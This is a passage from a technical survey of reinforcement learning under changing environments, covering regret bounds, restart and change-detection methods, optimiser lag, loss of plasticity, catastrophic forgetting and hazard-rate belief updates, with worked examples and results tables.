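Besbes and colleagues tested restarts in a simulation with two actions and runs of 3,000 to 40,000 steps. With a fixed variation budget of 3, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, where T is the run length, close to the predicted exponent of 2/3. When the budget grew as T^0.9, the exponent rose to 1.00, so the average regret per step did not shrink as runs grew longer. Mao and colleagues compared their algorithm with and without restarts on a simulated task that is hard to explore. With abrupt changes, the version with restarts earned 1.36 times as much reward.

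The designer has to know D to choose the right window or restart interval, but usually doesn't. One possible default is a window of T^(2/3) steps, or 10,000 steps in a run of a million. Stale data then adds regret of 10,000 × D, so the bound guarantees nothing once D reaches 100. With a window tuned to D = 100, the average loss would be only about 0.05 per step. Mao and colleagues instead let a second bandit algorithm choose the restart interval by trial and error. This adds regret of about T^(3/4), or roughly 0.03 per step over a million steps, before counting the effect of episode length.

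Fixed schedules also do poorly when changes are rare but large, because the agent keeps forgetting even when nothing has changed. If a run of T steps consists of L stretches in which the environment is constant, the best possible regret is about √(LT). According to Wei and Luo, fixed restarts, windows and discounts achieve L^(1/3) T^(2/3) at best. For ten stretches in a million steps, that is a regret of about 21,500 instead of 3,200.

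### A method for an unknown budget

Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, works without prior knowledge of D or L. It takes a learning algorithm designed for a constant environment, adds tests for change, and restarts the algorithm whenever a test detects one. The underlying algorithm has to supply an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, one that is very unlikely to be too low while the environment is constant.

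A change can reduce the agent's rewards below its estimates, which it can observe directly. A change can also make a previously poor action the best one, which the agent can easily miss because it has almost stopped trying that action.

To detect the second kind of change, MASTER starts new copies of the algorithm at random times, with different lifetimes. A block of 1,024 steps, for example, has 256 slots for four-step copies. MASTER fills each with probability 1/16, which gives about 16 such copies. At every step, only the copy with the shortest lifetime acts and learns, while the others pause. Short-lived copies can detect large changes quickly, and long-lived copies can eventually detect small ones. MASTER restarts everything if a copy earns clearly more than the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block, or if the rewards over the whole block fall clearly short of the estimates.

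For bandits and episodic MDPs, the regret is about the smaller of √(LT) and D^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T. No algorithm can achieve a better rate, even if it knows L and D.

The guarantee concerns very long runs, however, and the tests need wide margins to avoid false alarms. For a copy that lasts n steps, the margin in the first test is at least

9 × 6 × (log₂ T + 1) × ln(T/δ) / √n,

where δ is the allowed probability of error. With T = 1,000,000 and δ set to one in a million, this is about 31 even if the copy lasts for the entire run. Since rewards never exceed 1, the test can't trigger a restart. The margin in the second test is at least 10, so that test can't trigger one either.

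*Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) also found that MASTER's change detection is ineffective for runs of up to at least 1.24 billion steps, so the method behaves like an agent that restarts at random times and keeps some memory. In the paper's bandit experiments, methods that used quickest change detection, the theory behind CUSUM, detected the changes and performed better.

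### What the bounds leave out

Most of these bounds measure change from one episode to the next, comparing step 50 of one episode, for example, with step 50 of the following one. Mao and colleagues and Ding and colleagues note that their budgets place no limit on differences between steps of the same episode. If the actuator reverses at step 50 of every episode, the budget is zero, because the agent can learn a separate policy for each step number. If it reverses at unpredictable steps, nearly every episode uses up some of the budget, and the bound does not separately measure how fast the agent could recover before the episode ends. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) still defines both regret and the budget from episode to episode. Wei and Luo also cover MDPs without episodes, where they count change at every step.

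The bounds also assume that the agent has no prior knowledge of the possible contexts. The lower bounds depend on this, since their proofs use changes that each make earlier experience useless. Meta-learning supplies this knowledge. A robot that already has a good policy for each actuator mode only has to find out which mode it is in, and the time this takes doesn't depend on the number of states and actions. With d = 1 and a dwell time of 200 steps, it uses the wrong mode's policy 9% of the time and loses about 0.18 per step. The loss still grows in proportion to time, but the rate depends on the detection delay instead of the size of the MDP. The robot has this advantage only as long as the true context resembles one it has trained on.

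Other kinds of structure help too. The variation budget counts only the largest change in any state, so it is the same whether one road closes or every road does. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) studies an agent that goes through a series of deployments, each with a fixed MDP and n observations. Between deployments, at most a fraction f of the rewards and transition probabilities may change, by any amount.

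Their algorithm chooses how far back to use data separately for each state-action pair's reward and for its transitions. It starts with data from the current deployment and adds earlier deployments one by one, most recent first, until no single value is consistent with all the estimates so far, allowing for noise. The agent can therefore discard old data about the parts of the environment that have changed and keep it for the rest. If f, the fraction that changes, is small enough relative to the number of states, the bound on long-run average loss is proportional to √(f/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so reducing f to a quarter of its value halves the bound. The agent only has to remember about 1/f deployments.

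Maity and colleagues compared the algorithm with one that used the same length of memory for everything, in a simulated MDP with 50 states and 4 actions. When four rewards and four sets of transition probabilities changed at each boundary, separate memories reduced the average loss over the last 40 deployments by 28.2%. When only one of each changed, they reduced it by 65.2%. An agent that kept all its data did worse and worse as deployments accumulated.

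These results rely on favourable conditions. The agent knows when each deployment begins, so it has no detection delay, and it knows f. It also receives independent samples from all states and actions, whereas a real agent has to reach a state to learn about it. A change with a simple cause also may not be sparse in this sense. For example, a single hidden variable can describe a reversed actuator, but the reversal alters the transitions in every state where the robot can move.

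### The time needed to compute a new solution

Regret bounds are stated in terms of steps of experience and do not include computing time. Even an agent that knows exactly what has changed may need a long calculation to work out the consequences, because a change in one state can affect the value of every state that leads to it.

Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, studied how long this calculation takes. An algorithm has solved an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps, and an adversary then makes a long series of tiny changes. Each change affects a single state-action pair and shifts probability from one next state to another. The algorithm sees every change and has to keep its estimate of the best achievable return up to date. Papadimitriou and Peng proved that, in the worst case, the average time per change is at least

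(SAH)^(1−o(1)),

unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. The term o(1) shrinks to zero as the problem grows, so the time is almost proportional to the size of the problem. The result holds even for rough estimates, such as whether the best return ever reaches H/4 or always stays below H/100. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, SAH is a billion. A computer that performs a billion operations per second would need about a second for each update.

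SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to SETH, no algorithm is substantially faster for large k. More precisely, for every δ > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−δ)n) steps.

The proof connects k-SAT to MDPs through a problem about two collections of N sets. The problem is to decide whether some set in the first collection contains an entire set from the second, or whether all such pairs barely overlap. Earlier researchers had proved that this takes almost N² steps if SETH is true. Papadimitriou and Peng encode the first collection in the transitions of an MDP, then represent the sets of the second one at a time, each with a short series of tiny changes. The best achievable return becomes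 high if a set in the first collection contains the current set from the second. An algorithm with fast updates could therefore solve the set problem quickly, and so could also solve k-SAT quickly.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted SETH, as Chukhin (2026) recounts in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*. For any fixed k, their algorithms solve k-SAT in

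2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, a running time that Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) discuss in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a more elementary refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which SETH implies, as Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem is still correct, but the exception in it now applies. It no longer supports the conclusion that updates have to be slow.

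The conclusion may still be true, because a fast algorithm for k-SAT doesn't provide fast updates, even though fast updates would lead to such an algorithm. Chukhin makes the same point about two other problems whose apparent difficulty had rested partly on these hypotheses. Brunner and colleagues show that an older and weaker hypothesis can replace the Exponential Time Hypothesis in many proofs that a problem needs nearly exponential time. It doesn't repair this proof, because it allows k-SAT algorithms that take 2^((1−δ)n) steps, and the proof only turns fast updates into an algorithm of that speed.

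The new algorithms also bring no practical speed-up. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. Engineers therefore still have the same methods for updating a solution.

Papadimitriou and Peng used their result to suggest that restarting might be better than updating, and that argument has lost its support too. Their result for MDPs that change only by gaining new actions doesn't depend on SETH. In that case, an algorithm can keep an approximate solution up to date in time that depends on the horizon and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of states.

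## Why learning by weight updates lags behind fast change

Most of the algorithms behind these bounds keep explicit estimates, which a restart can erase at once. A deep reinforcement learning agent instead stores what it has learned in neural network weights, which it changes through many small updates. After a change point, those updates still draw on stored experience, value estimates and gradient averages from the old context. The agent can therefore lag long after the evidence of a change is clear.

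### One change inside the learner

In this version of the reversed-actuator example, the robot sees its rewards, because it needs them to learn. With a memory and a policy for each mode, it could switch policies as soon as it received its first −1, whereas adapting by changing its weights can take tens of thousands of steps.

Many deep reinforcement learners keep recent transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, which lets them reuse experience that is hard to collect. Suppose the buffer holds the last 150,000 transitions, all from normal mode, when the actuator reverses. After 1,500 more steps, 99% of the buffer still predates the reversal.

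The network's input is the same in both modes, so it learns the average of the two outcomes. If a fraction f of the buffer is stale, the policy for normal mode appears to earn f × 1 + (1 − f) × (−1) = 2f − 1 per step, and the policy for reversed mode appears to earn 1 − 2f. The cautious policy earns 0.5 in either mode. If the robot keeps trying all three policies at a constant rate, its estimates change as follows:

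| Steps since the reversal | Stale share of buffer | Normal-mode policy | Reversed-mode policy | Policy that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | −1 | Normal mode |
| 37,500 | 75% | 0.5 | −0.5 | Normal mode and cautious, tied |
| 75,000 | 50% | 0 | 0 | Cautious |
| 112,500 | 25% | −0.5 | 0.5 | Cautious and reversed mode, tied |
| 150,000 | 0% | −1 | 1 | Reversed mode |

The robot drives the wrong way for 37,500 steps and moves cautiously for another 75,000 before it adopts the right policy. If the mode flips every 30,000 steps, each mode's share of the buffer eventually stays between 40% and 60%, and the robot never leaves the cautious policy. A robot that had stopped exploring would do worse, since it would gather no new evidence about the policies it had given up.

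Old value estimates cause a further delay. A common way to train a value network Q is to compare its estimate for each transition with the target

y = r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and Q⁻ is a frozen copy of the network that the algorithm refreshes at intervals. Even if the transition is fresh, only the reward r and the next state s′ come from the new context. The rest of the target comes from Q⁻, which still reflects the old one.

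Corrections then travel backwards one step per refresh. Suppose a wrong turn now leads the robot into a wall 20 steps later. The network first learns the penalty for the last step before the wall and, after a refresh, for the step before that. With a refresh every 1,000 updates, the penalty takes about 20,000 updates to reach the turn. Targets that include several real rewards shorten this delay, and generalisation between similar states can shorten or lengthen it.

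Clearing the replay buffer doesn't remove all outdated experience. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Space-Sampled Value Decay* that it also survives indirectly in the weights, including in estimates for states the agent no longer visits.

### Adam's memory of old gradients

The optimiser decides how far each weight moves. The most popular one in deep reinforcement learning, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

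m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the weight θ by

θ ← θ − α m̂ / (√v̂ + ε), with m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ).

Here α is the step size, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and t counts updates since training began. Dividing by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ corrects for both averages starting at zero. With a steady gradient, every step has size α, whatever the gradient's scale.

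The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m averages over roughly the last 10 gradients and v over the last 1,000. After a sudden change, m adjusts long before v does. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out the effect for a gradient that has been constant for a long time and then jumps by a factor k. After n further updates, the step is

(β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ)) / √(β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ))

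times its normal size. For a gradient that rises or falls tenfold, this gives:

| Updates since the jump | Step size if gradients grow tenfold | Step size if gradients shrink tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| 17 | 5.2 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| 3,000 | 1.0 | 0.41 |

When gradients grow, the steps overshoot and can damage what the network has already learned. When gradients shrink, learning slows for thousands of updates. One change of context can cause both problems in turn if it produces a burst of large errors that inflates v, the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, and then smaller errors that still need correcting.

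The direction of the step also lags. If a gradient keeps its size but changes sign, m takes seven updates to change sign too, so Adam moves the weight the wrong way for the first six.

Setting β₁ equal to β₂ removes the overshoot in this model, because the average of a set of numbers can't exceed their root mean square. But Ellis and colleagues found this no better than ordinary Adam in tests on Atari games and the survival game Craftax-Classic. They got better results by resetting t to zero whenever the learning target changed, while keeping m and v. On ten Atari games, a value-learning agent scored 65.7% of the human level with this method and 28.8% with ordinary Adam. Resetting m and v as well gave only 23.5%, so the old averages were evidently still useful.

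In these experiments, the rules of the game stay constant and the learner itself causes the changes, such as a refresh of Q⁻ or a new batch of data. In Craftax-Classic, the measured gradient size jumped by only about 29%, for which the formula gives a peak step of 1.27 times the normal size. A reversed actuator could well cause a larger jump, but the experiments did not include changes like that.

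### Learning fails below a certain dwell time

*Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) directly measures how the time between changes affects learning by weight updates. It examines whether an agent can learn to adjust its own exploration. An agent that has settled on one behaviour explores little, but it has to explore more after a change. A meta-gradient method estimates how a slightly different exploration setting would have altered the outcome of recent weight updates, then moves the setting in the direction that would have improved that outcome.

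The main test, Two Colors, was a five-by-five grid with two objects. One was worth +1 and the other −1, and the values swapped at regular intervals. The agents had no memory, so they had to relearn the values through weight updates after every swap, whereas an agent with memory could have identified them by picking up one object. The agents made one update every 16 steps and ran for 10 million steps, with ten random seeds.

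| Steps between swaps | Weight updates between swaps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 625 | No learning with any method |
| 25,000 | About 1,560 | No gain from meta-gradients over a fixed, well-tuned setting |
| 50,000 to 500,000 | 3,125 to 31,250 | Clear gain for meta-gradients that used detailed performance statistics |

Luketina and colleagues expected the advantage to grow as the swaps became more frequent, but it grew only up to a certain frequency. The agents had no replay buffer and used plain gradient descent for their policies, so neither stale replay nor Adam's averages can explain the failure at 10,000 steps. The policy didn't get enough updates to reverse its preference before the next swap.

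With 100,000 steps between swaps, a method given recent rewards, prediction errors and value estimates raised exploration soon after each swap, and the agent earned 44% more than with the fixed setting. Without these statistics, the exploration setting hardly changed and the gain was 6%.

A second test used randomly generated grid worlds in which both the rewards and the walls changed. All methods did worse as the changes became more frequent, and the decline was much steeper when the worlds came from a set of 1,000 than when the same four kept returning. The agents evidently had less to relearn when a world returned.

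### Updating after every step

Another way to reduce the lag is to have no buffer. A streaming learner updates its weights after every step using only the latest transition, which it then discards. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues, 2026) tested such learners on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal.

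The robot started with a trained policy and spent 500,000 steps in familiar conditions. Then one leg abruptly jammed, the goals moved three metres to the side, or the floor became slippery, and the change lasted for 1.5 million steps. (The paper gives the new friction coefficient as −1.8, which is physically impossible.) Every 10,000 steps, the researchers measured the robot's success rate over 50 test episodes.

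They compared Adam with overshooting-bounded gradient descent (ObGD), an optimiser that caps each step at

min( α, 1 / (κ δ ‖z‖₁) ),

where δ is the size of the prediction error, or 1 if the error is smaller, z is a fading sum of recent gradients, ‖z‖₁ adds up the absolute values of its entries, and κ is a constant. A surprising transition therefore can't push the weights too far. The adaptive version also scales each weight's step by past gradient sizes, as Adam does. The comparison included proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that collects a batch of experience, makes several updates and discards the batch. The table gives the highest success rate each method reached, followed by its average over the 1.5 million steps, with five seeds:

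| Method | Jammed leg | Moved goals | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, frozen | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO in batches | 41%, 11% | 6%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| Streaming, Adam | 19%, 8% | 11%, 3% | 3%, 0% |
| Streaming, ObGD | 94%, 64% | 81%, 31% | 42%, 11% |
| Streaming, adaptive ObGD | 97%, 75% | 66%, 18% | 37%, 10% |
| Streaming, adaptive ObGD with layer normalisation | 86%, 54% | 85%, 44% | 68%, 28% |

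Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to keep them in a workable range. The limit on step size seems to have mattered more than streaming, since streaming with Adam did no better than PPO on the jammed leg.

The gap between the highest and average rates reflects slow or unstable recovery. At 50 steps a second, 1.5 million steps would take more than eight hours. The study shows that, given enough time, weight updates can adapt an agent to a context very different from its original training, but it does not test rapid changes because each run contained only one change.

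The learners did less well with robot arms. When the target for pushing a cube moved, the best method reached 78% success, but performance then fell to about 20%. A humanoid robot with stiff and jammed joints moved a box in at most 25% of attempts after adaptation, up from 8% before.

### Damage that builds up over many changes

Even if the agent recovers from one change, repeated changes can leave it worse off. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while learning new ones. The agent uses the same weights in every context, so an update for one context also alters its behaviour in the others.

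*Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2024) illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The best route to the exit is the short one through the centre, unless a trap there is active. The agent can see whether the trap is active, so in principle it could store both routes. It learned the short route in 4,000 rounds of training, then forgot it almost immediately when the trap became active. When the trap disappeared 12,000 rounds later, the agent kept taking the longer route for about 2,000 rounds before it returned to the short one. The same algorithm with a lookup table in place of the network forgot nothing, because each table entry belonged to only one situation.

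Practising old tasks alongside new ones prevents permanent forgetting, but performance on the old tasks can still collapse temporarily. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) reported this effect in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, using four common algorithms and 50 seeds. Their agents learned three labelled versions of a pole-balancing task, each of which scrambled the measurements differently. After each new version was introduced, the agents kept collecting data from the old ones, and every update used equal amounts of data from each version.

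With all four algorithms, performance on earlier versions still dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or fully, a pattern called the stability gap. Measuring performance only at the end of each task can miss this pattern, so the researchers tested the old tasks every 15 steps after a switch. The drop occurred whether or not they reset the optimiser and the buffers.

They also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between the weights before and after learning a new task. For two of the four algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high all along this line, even though it had collapsed temporarily during training. The weights could therefore have reached the same end point without the collapse. An agent whose context changes often may spend much of its time in such collapses.

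Loss of plasticity is a different kind of damage, in which the network becomes worse at learning anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gives the best-known demonstration in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant with eight joints earned reward for moving forward quickly and efficiently, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The friction between its feet and the floor changed abruptly every 2 million steps, so it had to adjust its gait.

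Across 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change in friction, then did worse and worse. Specially tuning the Adam optimizer helped, but performance still declined markedly after the first two changes. Adding continual backpropagation, which resets little-used parts of the network, and a small penalty on large weights let PPO adapt to new friction levels with little or no loss of plasticity.

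PPO also collapsed in 30 runs with constant friction, so the changes in friction were not the only cause. It improved for about 3 million steps before collapsing, and by 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. A reinforcement learner faces a changing problem even in a constant environment, because as its policy changes, it sees different states and has to learn new values for them.

Most units in the failing networks had become dormant. A typical unit outputs zero when its input is negative. If its input is negative for every example, the gradient through it is also zero, and gradient descent can no longer change its incoming weights. The remaining units became more alike, and the weights grew. In a separate test on recognising scrambled digits, about 60% of the units became dormant when the network was trained with the Adam optimiser.

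The ant experiment keeps conditions fixed for 2 million steps at a time, which is long compared with the intervals in the Two Colors test. It is therefore evidence about prolonged learning and many changes, not fast ones. Dohare and colleagues add that plasticity loss may not appear at all over only a few tasks.

### Remedies and their costs

An agent that detects a change can discard the data from before it. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) tests this with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model. The agent runs a CUSUM test on its prediction errors. When the test signals a change, the agent keeps its network but cuts its replay buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the most recent 10,000, so the remaining stale data soon drop out.

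Yang tested a simulated walking robot under two abrupt changes, with three seeds each. One doubled gravity and the other halved the strength of the motors. The table compares the average return when the agent simply kept learning, when it replaced its predictive model with a fresh one, and when it discarded old data:

| Change and period after it | Keep learning | Fresh model | Discard old data |
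|---|---|---|---|
| Double gravity, first 30,000 frames | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Double gravity, next 60,000 frames | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Half motor strength, first 30,000 frames | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Half motor strength, next 60,000 frames | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding data sped up recovery, but in the later period the agent performed only about as well as a fresh model. In these comparisons, Yang told the agent when the change occurred. In a further test with doubled gravity, the detector detected the change 200 to 1,000 frames late, and the agent still recovered to about the same level. Late detection caused little of the lag, because flushing the buffer took about 10,000 frames and relearning took longer. The three seeds shared one trained starting point, so they are not fully independent.

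Discarding data hurts performance when the change is mild. With gravity at 1.5 times its normal value, the agent that kept all its data returned to about 900, roughly its level before the change. The agent that discarded data reached only about 716, because much of that data was still useful.

Value decay attacks the stale estimates in the weights and needs no detector. The method of Störck and colleagues repeatedly picks random states, whether or not the agent has visited them lately, and moves their values towards a neutral baseline b:

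Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η b.

Each step removes a fraction η of the old estimate, so a value that receives no other update keeps (1 − η)^τ of it after τ steps. With η = 0.001, that is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. In a simulation of a car whose engine gradually weakened, this decay made the agent look for new ways up a hill once its usual swing no longer reached the top.

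Störck and colleagues derive a bound on the error in the estimate of an unvisited value. Complete forgetting minimizes this bound if the old estimate's original error plus the change since then exceeds the baseline's error. Otherwise, keeping the old estimate unchanged minimizes it. The agent usually can't tell which case applies, so partial decay is a hedge.

Adding decay improved on the original algorithm in all six test environments, with ten seeds. It also gave the best average rank of the methods compared, though PPO came close and the lead was not statistically significant. The method adds settings to tune and needs a way to generate realistic states, which is easy for a joint with known limits but hard for camera images.

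Locally constrained policy optimisation (LCPO), developed by Hamadanian and colleagues, preserves old behaviour instead. It improves the policy on recent data but allows only updates that barely change the policy's action probabilities on stored examples from different contexts. In the grid with the trap, the agent returned to its short route almost instantly when the trap disappeared.

LCPO was also tested on five simulated control tasks with changing wind and on a computer system that has to deal with slow requests. On the control tasks, it beat the other online learners overall and came closest to an agent that had trained on all conditions in advance. Storing 500 examples from 8 to 20 million steps of experience was enough for these tasks. On one recorded workload from the computer system, LCPO's delays averaged between 1,048 and 1,076 (lower is better), depending on a threshold, compared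 with 1,701 for the best other online learner and 984 for the agent trained in advance. On a second workload, LCPO did not clearly improve on a simple learner with no protection against forgetting.

LCPO requires the agent to observe its context and be able to measure how different two contexts are. It can't protect separate behaviour for the two actuator modes if the robot has no input that distinguishes them. If the agent leaves a context before learning a good policy, LCPO preserves the poor one. It also doesn't speed up learning in a new context.

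Resetting units restores the ability to learn. Continual backpropagation scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over time. It gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so a reset unit at first has no effect on the network's output. Resets are rare; in one image test by Dohare and colleagues, a 512-unit layer had one reset about every 200 updates.

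The main evidence for resetting units in reinforcement learning is the ant experiment, which also needed a penalty on large weights because results otherwise depended heavily on the settings. On the four-legged robot, Vitchutripop and colleagues found that adding resets to adaptive ObGD gave the earliest recovery after the goals moved, but also the largest decline while conditions were still familiar. With a jammed leg, resets lowered average success from 75% to 70%. Replacing one unit every few hundred updates keeps a network trainable over millions of steps, but it can't produce a new policy in the short time before the environment changes again.

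### When to keep old knowledge

Remedies that discard information conflict with remedies that protect it, because the same data can be misleading now and useful later. Data recorded while the actuator worked normally is harmful while the actuator is reversed, but becomes useful again as soon as it recovers. The network can keep both behaviours if it has an input that reveals the mode and updates for one mode don't change its behaviour in the other. Without such an input, it can't represent both, so learning one overwrites the other.

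Whether keeping old knowledge is worthwhile depends on how often old contexts return. If protecting it slows learning in each new context by 5,000 steps but saves 50,000 steps of relearning when an old context returns, protection is worthwhile when more than about one change in eleven brings back an old context. A worn bearing never becomes new again, so data from its early life lose their value. But traffic patterns repeat daily, so an agent that discards what it learned about the morning rush every afternoon has to relearn it the next day. Some commercial systems retrain on fresh data every few hours, which suits conditions that last much longer than that.

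No single rate of forgetting suits every environment. Hamadanian and colleagues tested a method that protects weights that mattered in the recent past, with memories of 1, 3 and 10 million samples. The best memory length depended on how the wind changed, and even when tuned separately for each wind pattern, the method did no better than LCPO.

Protecting weights can work better than resetting parts of the network when change is gradual. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) changed the masses of four simulated walking bodies every ten episodes, following a slow, noisy wave. Methods that protect weights, or tie them to slowly changing copies, learned better than continual backpropagation or resetting the network's last layer. This doesn't contradict the ant experiment, where resets helped, because that experiment used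 abrupt changes and a different learning algorithm. The wave also keeps returning to similar masses, so an agent benefits from remembering what it learned earlier.

Chua and colleagues chose smooth drift because they consider it more natural than abrupt switches, and they suggest that abrupt changes may demand more plasticity. Three of the six environments that Störck and colleagues used to test value decay also change by small steps in one direction. The old policy is still nearly right after a small step, so an agent that learns slowly can keep up. Success under smooth drift is therefore weak evidence that a method would handle a reversal, which can make the old policy the worst one available.

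## Why agents that infer their context get stuck on old evidence

An agent with fixed weights avoids the slow relearning described above, because a change in its memory is enough to switch it to another policy it has already learned. But the memory can also be slow to change. Most methods assume that the context stays constant, so they treat old evidence as relevant indefinitely.

### From experience to action with fixed weights

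At each step, these agents choose an action based on the current state and a summary of their experience, observe the next state and reward, and update the summary. The methods differ in the form of the summary.

In RL², the summary is a list of numbers m inside a recurrent network. At every step the network computes

m ← f(m, s, a, r, e),

where s is the new state, a and r are the last action and reward, and e marks the end of an episode. The network then turns m into action probabilities. Training adjusts the whole network to increase reward, so nothing forces m to be a probability distribution. It only has to hold whatever information about the context helps the agent earn more.

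In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI tested whether the memory of a recurrent network controlling a robot hand contained information about the cube. A separate small network read that memory and predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were little better than guesses at the start of a run, but their accuracy rose to over 80% as the hand handled the cube. Accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50% to 60%, possibly because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

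In PEARL, the policy receives the summary as a single value of the context variable z, drawn once per episode. If the context changes mid-episode, z stays the same until the next episode begins.

In VariBAD, a recurrent network produces the belief, which is a set of means and variances. During training, a second network, the decoder, has to predict the transitions and rewards of the whole trajectory from the belief. This forces the belief to carry information about the context.

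An in-context agent keeps a raw record of its experience and usually processes it with a transformer. Each layer of the transformer gives every earlier entry a weight that depends on the entry and the current step, then adds up the weighted entries. After several layers, the transformer produces an action. In principle it can give recent entries more weight, but whether it does depends on training.

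### Evidence about a constant context adds up without limit

Run and Ding write the inference that such agents approximate as Bayes' rule for a constant context:

b(c) ∝ p(c) × p_c(x₁) × p_c(x₂) × … × p_c(x_N).

Here b(c) is the agent's belief that it is in context c, p(c) is the probability of c before any experience, and p_c(x) is the probability of outcome x in context c. An outcome is the state and reward that follow an action.

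With only two contexts, a single number can represent the belief. For the reversed actuator, let L be the log-odds of normal mode, ln(P(normal) / P(reversed)). Each sensor reading x then changes it by

L ← L + ℓ, with ℓ = ln(p_normal(x) / p_reversed(x)).

With d = 1, ℓ averages +0.5 per step in normal mode and −0.5 in reversed mode. After 200 steps in normal mode, L is about 100, give or take 14 from noise, so the odds favor normal mode by about 10⁴³ to 1. If the actuator then reverses, the robot needs about 200 more steps to return to even odds.

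It drives the wrong way for nearly all of that time. If p is the probability of normal mode, the policy for normal mode gets an average reward of 2p − 1 per step, and the cautious policy gets 0.5. The cautious policy is therefore best only when p is between 25% and 75% (L between −1.1 and 1.1), and the belief crosses that range in four or five steps.

The delay grows with the time spent in the earlier mode, so 1,000 steps in normal mode take about 1,000 steps to undo. In the long run, L depends only on how much more time the actuator has spent in one mode than in the other. If the actuator starts in normal mode and switches modes every 200 steps, L rises to about 100, falls to about 0 and rises again. The robot uses the policy for normal mode almost all the time and averages about zero reward per step, compared with 0.5 for the cautious policy.

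This calculation is correct. If the context can't change, a long run of readings that suggest reversed mode must be noise, and Bayes' rule treats it that way. The reset in CUSUM prevents this build-up of old evidence.

PEARL has a similar problem because it multiplies together one bell curve for each past transition. Suppose the curves all have the same width, and are centred on z = 0 for transitions from normal mode and z = 1 for transitions from reversed mode. After 200 transitions in normal mode and n in reversed mode, the product is centred on n/(200 + n), which reaches the midpoint only when n = 200. At n = 100 the centre is at one third, which describes neither mode. The product also narrows with every transition, so the agent's uncertainty shrinks even while its estimate is wrong.

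An in-context agent with a limited record recovers sooner because old entries drop out. If it weights all entries equally and its record holds the last 100 steps, it returns to even odds after 50 steps in the new mode. With a 16-step record it needs 8 steps, but 16 readings are less reliable than 100. Their sum would point to the wrong mode about 2% of the time even if the mode never changed.

### A belief that allows for change

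The agent can avoid the build-up by allowing for a possible change before every reading. If the hazard rate is h, it first adjusts its probability p of normal mode:

p ← (1 − h)p + h(1 − p).

It then applies Bayes' rule to the new reading as before. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the combined update in terms of log-odds, which is equivalent to

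L ← ln( ((1 − h)e^L + h) / (he^L + 1 − h) ) + ℓ.

When h = 0, the first term is L, and evidence adds up as it does for a constant context. When h = 0.5, the first term is always zero, so the past has no influence. For values in between, the first term cannot exceed ln((1 − h)/h), however long the agent has spent in one mode. For h = 1/200, this limit is about 5.3.

Suppose the robot has been in normal mode for a long time when the actuator reverses. If every reading contributes the average amount of evidence, the two beliefs change as follows:

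| Readings since the reversal | Log-odds if the agent assumes a constant context (after 200 steps) | Log-odds with h = 1/200 | Probability of normal mode with h = 1/200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.9 | 99% |
| 2 | 99 | 3.1 | 96% |
| 4 | 98 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 6 | 97 | 0.9 | 72% |
| 8 | 96 | −0.1 | 48% |
| 10 | 95 | −0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1 | 25% |

With the hazard rate, the robot switches to the cautious policy after 6 readings, its belief reaches even odds after about 8, and it switches to the policy for reversed mode after 11. The time it has spent in normal mode hardly matters. The earlier CUSUM test took longer, 18 steps, because it allowed only one false alarm in 10,000 steps. The robot now needs less evidence to switch, so it also switches wrongly more often.

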